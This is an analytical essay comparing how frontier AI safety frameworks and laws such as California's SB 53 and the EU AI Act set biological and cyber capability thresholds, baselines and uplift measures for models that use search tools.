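OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still at version 2, from April 2025. Under it, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts assistance as counterfactual if it lets novices do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

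People had search engines in 2021 but no ChatGPT, so this baseline is ordinary search without modern AI. The threshold doesn't mention the model's own tools, but OpenAI's rule about testing with the best available scaffolds covers them, so retrieval counts for both the model and the baseline.

OpenAI's Critical thresholds explicitly mention tools. A "tool-augmented model" can meet the cybersecurity threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model can meet the biology threshold by what it does when connected to tools and laboratory equipment. Neither threshold has a baseline. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* suggests a reason when it says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Testers measure an increase from a starting point, which is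 close to zero if nobody could do the task before.

The year 2021 also affects which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning people could not already cause the harm without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. A danger would fail this test if the model only repeated what anyone could easily have looked up in 2021. But OpenAI also considers who could cause the harm, at what scale and at what cost, so a danger would be net new if a model let novices do what previously only experts could, even if every document involved was public.

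Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. An AI system reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The wording gives no baseline, so a reader can't tell whether the help is measured against a library, a search engine or an older chatbot.

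CB-2 concerns new weapons. An AI system reaches this threshold if a well-funded team could use the system to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Both thresholds refer to "AI systems", which could naturally include a connected search tool, but neither mentions search.

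Anthropic's 2023 baseline is probably closer to OpenAI's 2021 baseline than the dates suggest. GPT-4 was among the best models of 2023, and OpenAI's trial found only small average gains from using it. But the trial was short and the model couldn't browse, so it can't show that the baselines are equivalent.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the most explicit about retrieval. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe. It tests the model with the scaffolding and tools available in the planned deployment. It may publish a new report if added tools, such as "deep research automation", materially increase a released model's dangerous capabilities.

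Meta's rule might not cover tools that an attacker adds to an open-weight model, although the company says that when it tests a model, it also considers how someone might enhance it.

Meta compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, including those from other companies. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives its model a score of 51.9 on the VCT virology test, against 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's model is roughly level with its rivals, but this doesn't show that it is safe, since all three scores are more than twice the 22.1% that Ho and Berg reported for expert virologists.

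Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its Critical Capability Levels for threats that need its strictest measures, and it starts applying safeguards before a model reaches one. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Applying safeguards early is useful when a developer may later add search.

The table compares the thresholds whose wording bears most directly on retrieval.

| Threshold | Do the model's tools count? | What is the comparison? |
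|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biology | Yes, through the testing rule | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Yes, in the threshold itself | None |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Not specified, but refers to "AI systems" | None stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Not specified, but refers to "AI systems" | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Meta | Yes, those in the planned deployment | Uplift, with no date, and results for similar models |

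OpenAI's revision of its framework could change this wording, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced the revision in August, contained no new baseline or biology threshold.

### The European Code and OpenAI's tiers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. It leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and doesn't fix a baseline year. It also calls for testing models with tools that match the expected use and the abilities of likely attackers, so a developer that follows it should test with search on if those attackers would have it.

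OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to meet the Code, covers risks such as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to make weapons. Lowering a barrier implies a comparison with an earlier one, and two of OpenAI's biology tiers use different baselines for it. In Tier 1, a model gives minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or minor help to experts. In Tier 2, it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021.

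The same model could fit both descriptions. Today's search engines display AI-written answers, so a new model may add little to them but a great deal to the tools of 2021. A developer using these tiers should assign such a model to Tier 2. Otherwise, dangerous models could gradually come to look ordinary as search engines improve.

OpenAI's examples suggest how it treats retrieval. Tier 1 includes finding relevant papers and combining public information within separate fields. Tier 2 includes advice similar to talking with an expert, which a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals. A model that can find documents therefore belongs in Tier 1, and can move to Tier 2 if it can also explain and apply them. The distinction isn't sharp, because Tier 1 also includes step-by-step guidance and help with common problems.

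### California's exclusion for public information

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote a framework partly to comply with this law, and it includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These thresholds are much lower than those in the company's Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

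Under SB 53, information that a model outputs doesn't count toward catastrophic risk if it is otherwise "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots). The exclusion depends on what other sources offer, so it applies whether the model found the information through search or remembered it from training.

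The sewing machine from the earlier example shows how the exclusion might work:

- If the model quotes the manual's line about which needle to use, the owner could have read the same line online, and the exclusion clearly applies.
- If the model joins the manual to a needle maker's chart and names the right stretch needle, every fact is public but the combined answer may not be. Whether the exclusion applies depends on whether "information" means each fact or the whole answer.
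- If the model works out from the owner's description that she has put the needle in backwards, no web page contains that diagnosis of her machine. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, although it might cover general advice about reversed needles.

For joined answers, the words "in a substantially similar form" support judging the answer as a whole. Lawmakers wouldn't have needed those words if they had wanted to exclude any answer made from public facts. A developer could argue that a list of ten public facts is still public information. A court might accept this for a plain list but should be more doubtful if the model selected the facts from thousands, ordered them and left out the wrong ones.

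The choice of reading could make a large difference. Suppose the model with search solves 70 tasks: 25 by quoting one page, 30 by joining several pages and 15 by adapting what it found. Then 45 tasks still count if the exclusion covers only quoted answers, but only 15 do if it also covers joined ones. The law doesn't use a task count like this, but a developer deciding which results to take seriously would face the same choice.

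"Publicly accessible" also does not specify how hard a source can be to find. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar exclusion but limited it to information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person. SB 53 has no such limit, so a developer could argue that its exclusion covers a source that a novice would never have found without the model.

Another problem is that a chatbot's answer posted online is public, but its text came from a foundation model. If that page counted as an independent source, one model's dangerous answer could be used to justify the same answer from the next model. It is better to classify the page by where its text came from, though developers often won't be able to tell.

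The exclusion concerns information in a model's output, so it shouldn't cover an agent that carries out a cyberattack, even if the agent uses a published description of the flaw. SB 53 separately excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This might protect a developer whose model only passed requests to a powerful tool. Swapping in a weaker model, as in the test described earlier, would help show how much the original model contributed.

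Other states need not use the same approach. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, had no exclusion for public information. If another person caused the harm, the developer's conduct counted only if it was a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable. Under this test, a model that combined public pages into a workable plan could still be a substantial factor. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law more closely, so the June 2025 wording is useful mainly as an example of an alternative.

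SB 53's exclusion is sensible for a model that only repeats a well-known page, but it would be a poor general rule for capability thresholds. A developer that excluded every answer built from public information would ignore much of what makes retrieval-augmented models useful to an attacker.

### Opposite verdicts on one model

In the invented example, people solve 75 of 100 tasks with ordinary search and the model, and 50 with search but no AI. Suppose they would solve 40 with the tools of 2021, and 68 with today's search and the other AI models already available. The table applies a threshold of 20 extra tasks to each of these three baselines.

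| What people have without the new model | Tasks solved (invented) | Uplift from the new model | Crosses a threshold of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 40 | 35 | Yes |
| Today's search without AI | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| Today's search and other available models | 68 | 7 | No |

The model and its users are the same in every row. A larger trial wouldn't remove the disagreement. With 100 independent tasks in each condition, the 95% margin of error on each uplift is about 13 tasks. The uplift over 2021 tools is therefore between about 22 and 48 tasks, and the uplift over today's search and models is below 20. Evaluators using different baselines can each be confident in their results and still reach opposite verdicts.

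Of the 35 extra tasks, better search and newer web pages account for the first 10, which takes people from 40 to 50. Other AI models account for the next 18, and the new model adds 7. The first 10 shouldn't count against any AI model if people could get the same help by searching the web themselves.

Baselines set in 2021 are unclear about pages published later. A novice could read a helpful guide from 2024 today without AI, but not with the resources of 2021. Under a literal reading of OpenAI's wording, the guide's help would count as the model's uplift. Giving the comparison group today's web with all AI removed is simpler than recreating the 2021 web from archives. In this example, using today's web as the baseline lowers the uplift from 35 to 25.

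### Fixed and moving baselines

The main advantage of a fixed baseline is that evaluators can see when many small increases add up to a large one, as in the earlier example of five successive models. They can also compare models from different years on the same scale.

Fixed baselines become less realistic over time. Few people in 2030 will plan anything with only the tools of 2021, and a trial that made them do so would measure an unusual situation. Participants who are used to asking chatbots may also be worse at searching than people were in 2021. Their low scores would make the model look more helpful than it would in a comparison with 2021 users.

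A fixed threshold also stops distinguishing between leading models once they all cross it, so the label "High" won't show which ones need the most protection. The solution is to add higher thresholds, as companies already do, rather than move the baseline until some models fall below the threshold again.

Supporters of a moving baseline want to know what stronger safeguards on the new model would achieve. If its developer blocks dangerous requests but everyone can use another model, people still solve 68 tasks, so the safeguards prevent at most 7 from being solved. A developer with limited staff might reduce more risk by working on a different danger.

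This argument is sound about the effect of one company's safeguards, given what other companies do, but it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. In the example, AI adds 25 tasks to what people can do with ordinary search. Governments could address that whole increase by requiring safeguards on all the models, although no company acting alone could prevent more than a small part of it.

A moving baseline can also fall. Suppose a court orders a rival to withdraw its hosted model, and people without the new model can then solve 50 tasks instead of 68. The new model's uplift rises from 7 to 25, and the model crosses the threshold even though it hasn't changed. A developer that relied on the smaller figure would need to reassess its model whenever a rival restricted access to a competing one. This problem is less serious when the rival's model is open-weight, because copies remain available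 after the rival withdraws it.

Some proposals move the limit for other reasons. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would let those limits change as safety methods improve and human abilities develop. Better safety methods could justify allowing more capability because they reduce the danger from a given model. Another company's release of a model is a much weaker reason, since it makes neither company's model safer.

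### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies biological capability against a fixed baseline, but the requirements that follow from the classification can change. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

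The clause doesn't let OpenAI reclassify a High model as safe. The public would still learn that the model had crossed the threshold and that the company had chosen weaker safeguards because of a rival. A company without such a clause might make the same decision under commercial pressure and disclose less.

Requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival is a weak protection, because the rival may have almost none. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 10%. OpenAI could cut its figure to 15% and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

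That judgement is hard because "High" covers a wide range. Suppose both companies use an absolute threshold of 60 tasks, and the rival's model solves 62 while OpenAI's solves 90. Both models are High, but weaker safeguards on OpenAI's would help attackers with 28 tasks that the rival's model can't do. The clause makes most sense when the rival's model is at least as capable, just as easy to obtain, and already known to likely attackers. OpenAI could improve the clause by adding these conditions.

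Critics of relative risk, including Williams and colleagues, worry that several companies could each excuse themselves by pointing to the others. OpenAI's clause limits this, since a company that must keep higher standards than its rival can't have the lowest. But it can still lower its standards a long way if the least careful company does.

Anthropic relies mainly on disclosure and approval requirements for protection. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks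 in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

This gives readers more information than a marginal figure alone, and approval by two bodies makes a hasty decision less likely. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stricter than a rival's when it makes such an argument. OpenAI's clause includes that requirement but has no equivalent list of what the company must explain. A developer could adopt both protections.

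### Why training compute misses retrieval

Some laws use training compute to determine which models they cover. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate compute before training ends, when the finished model isn't yet available for capability tests.

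Connecting a search tool barely adds to a model's training compute, and even teaching the model to search well uses very little by these standards. A common approximation puts training compute at

6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of search practice would take about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. That is 0.006% of California's threshold and 0.06% of the European one. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model must also generate its practice searches, but even ten times as much would hardly affect the total.

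On Kale's factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 with search did about as well as GPT-5 without it. A compute threshold that covered only GPT-5, the larger model, could therefore miss comparable capability in a smaller model with search. GPT-5 still did better when both could search, so compute is of some use as a guide to capability.

The rules for companies that modify existing models have the same gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, that threshold is about 550 times the compute used in the search training above.

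Compute thresholds are better for choosing which developers must run tests than for measuring danger. Lawmakers could keep them for choosing developers and separately cover companies that connect a model of any size to hazardous material not freely available online.

Replacing compute with another measure of the model alone wouldn't solve the problem. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base its proposed limits mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a one-in-eight probability has a perplexity of 8. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

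Standard perplexity tests would also fail to measure retrieval. They measure how well the model predicts a fixed text without searching, so adding a search tool doesn't change the result. Testers could put useful documents in the model's input and measure perplexity again, but they would learn only that the documents made the text easier to predict, not whether the model could find those documents or act on them.

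### Options for models with search

An absolute threshold with tools is the simplest to apply. A developer turns search on, removes the test's answers from the web pages the model can reach, and checks whether the model solves at least 60 tasks. The test needs no human participants, and the developer can repeat it after each improvement to the search tool. It suits capabilities such as those at OpenAI's Critical level, because comparing the model with people doesn't change the result if they can do none of the tasks without it.

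On easier tasks, an absolute threshold credits the model with work that anyone could do with ordinary search. An uplift threshold avoids this, but it can miss a serious increase in risk on very hard tasks. If people succeed 1% of the time without the model and 5% with it, successful attempts become five times as common, but the uplift is only 4 percentage points, far below a 20-point threshold.

A developer could derive the threshold from the extra harm that society is willing to tolerate. Let *N*<sub>0</sub> be the number of attempts people would make without the model and *p*<sub>0</sub> their chance of success, with *N*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> the same figures once the model is available. Then

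extra successful attempts = *N*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> − *N*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose ten groups would try with or without the model, and society will accept at most 0.1 extra successes on average. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most one percentage point. If the model also encouraged more groups to try, the acceptable increase would be smaller.

A trial of ordinary size could not confirm so small a difference. Researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, and Hong and colleagues had 153 in total. Developers therefore have to rely on steps that people complete more often, such as growing cells, and on judgement about how those steps affect the whole attack. This means a threshold with a precise number can look more exact than the evidence behind it.

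A model can also pass an absolute threshold but fail an uplift threshold, or the reverse. The table shows four invented models, each tested on a different set of 100 tasks, with an absolute threshold of 60 and an uplift threshold of 20.

| Model | Alone with search | People with search | People with search and the model | Uplift | Which thresholds does it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 50 | 75 | 25 | Both |
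| Q | 70 | 66 | 74 | 8 | Absolute only |
| R | 45 | 30 | 58 | 28 | Uplift only |
| S | 40 | 30 | 38 | 8 | Neither |

Model Q does well on tasks that people can already do by searching. Model R does mediocre research on its own but gives good advice to someone who can notice its mistakes and break the work into parts. A developer that used only an absolute threshold would put strict safeguards on Q and overlook R. Reporting both scores shows what kind of danger each model poses.

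Running a full human trial for every model would be too slow, so the absolute test is better as a first step. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level without being able to establish that a model has reached it. A low score with search can do the same, provided that the developer leaves a large enough safety margin. If *S* is the score, *T* the threshold, *e* the margin for chance and *g* the gain expected from better tools, the developer should rule out the capability only if

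*S* + *e* + *g* < *T*.

For model R, *S* is 45 and *e* is about 10. If the developer allows another 10 tasks for better tools, the total is 65, so the developer can't rule out the capability and should run a human trial or apply the safeguards anyway. For model S, the total is 60, which is also just too high to rule it out. The drawback of this extra caution is that model S would need a trial or safeguards, even though a trial would show that it gives people little help.

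The developer can estimate *g* by testing an older model with today's search tools. If a model that solved 40 tasks two years ago now solves 52 with newer tools, an allowance of 12 is a reasonable starting point for a model that will remain in use for two years. Open-weight models need a larger allowance because they may stay in use much longer. Past gains may also underestimate future ones if tools improve faster than before.

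If the first test can't rule out the capability, the developer should apply the stronger safeguards while researchers run the human trial. The trial should compare people who have the model and ordinary search with people who have today's web without AI. If the uplift is clearly small, as for model Q, the developer could relax the safeguards. Researchers should also report how much the new model adds beyond other available models, but the developer should use that figure only to help decide which safeguards are worthwhile. If the developer also used it to decide whether the capability is dangerous, the answer could change whenever a rival released a model.

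Someone would still have to decide, based on values rather than measurement, how much extra harm is tolerable and how many harmless requests a developer may refuse to prevent it. Companies now make most of these decisions for their own models. If they published the baseline, the tools and the margin with each verdict, outsiders could at least tell whether a model passed because it was weak or because its developer chose a generous comparison.
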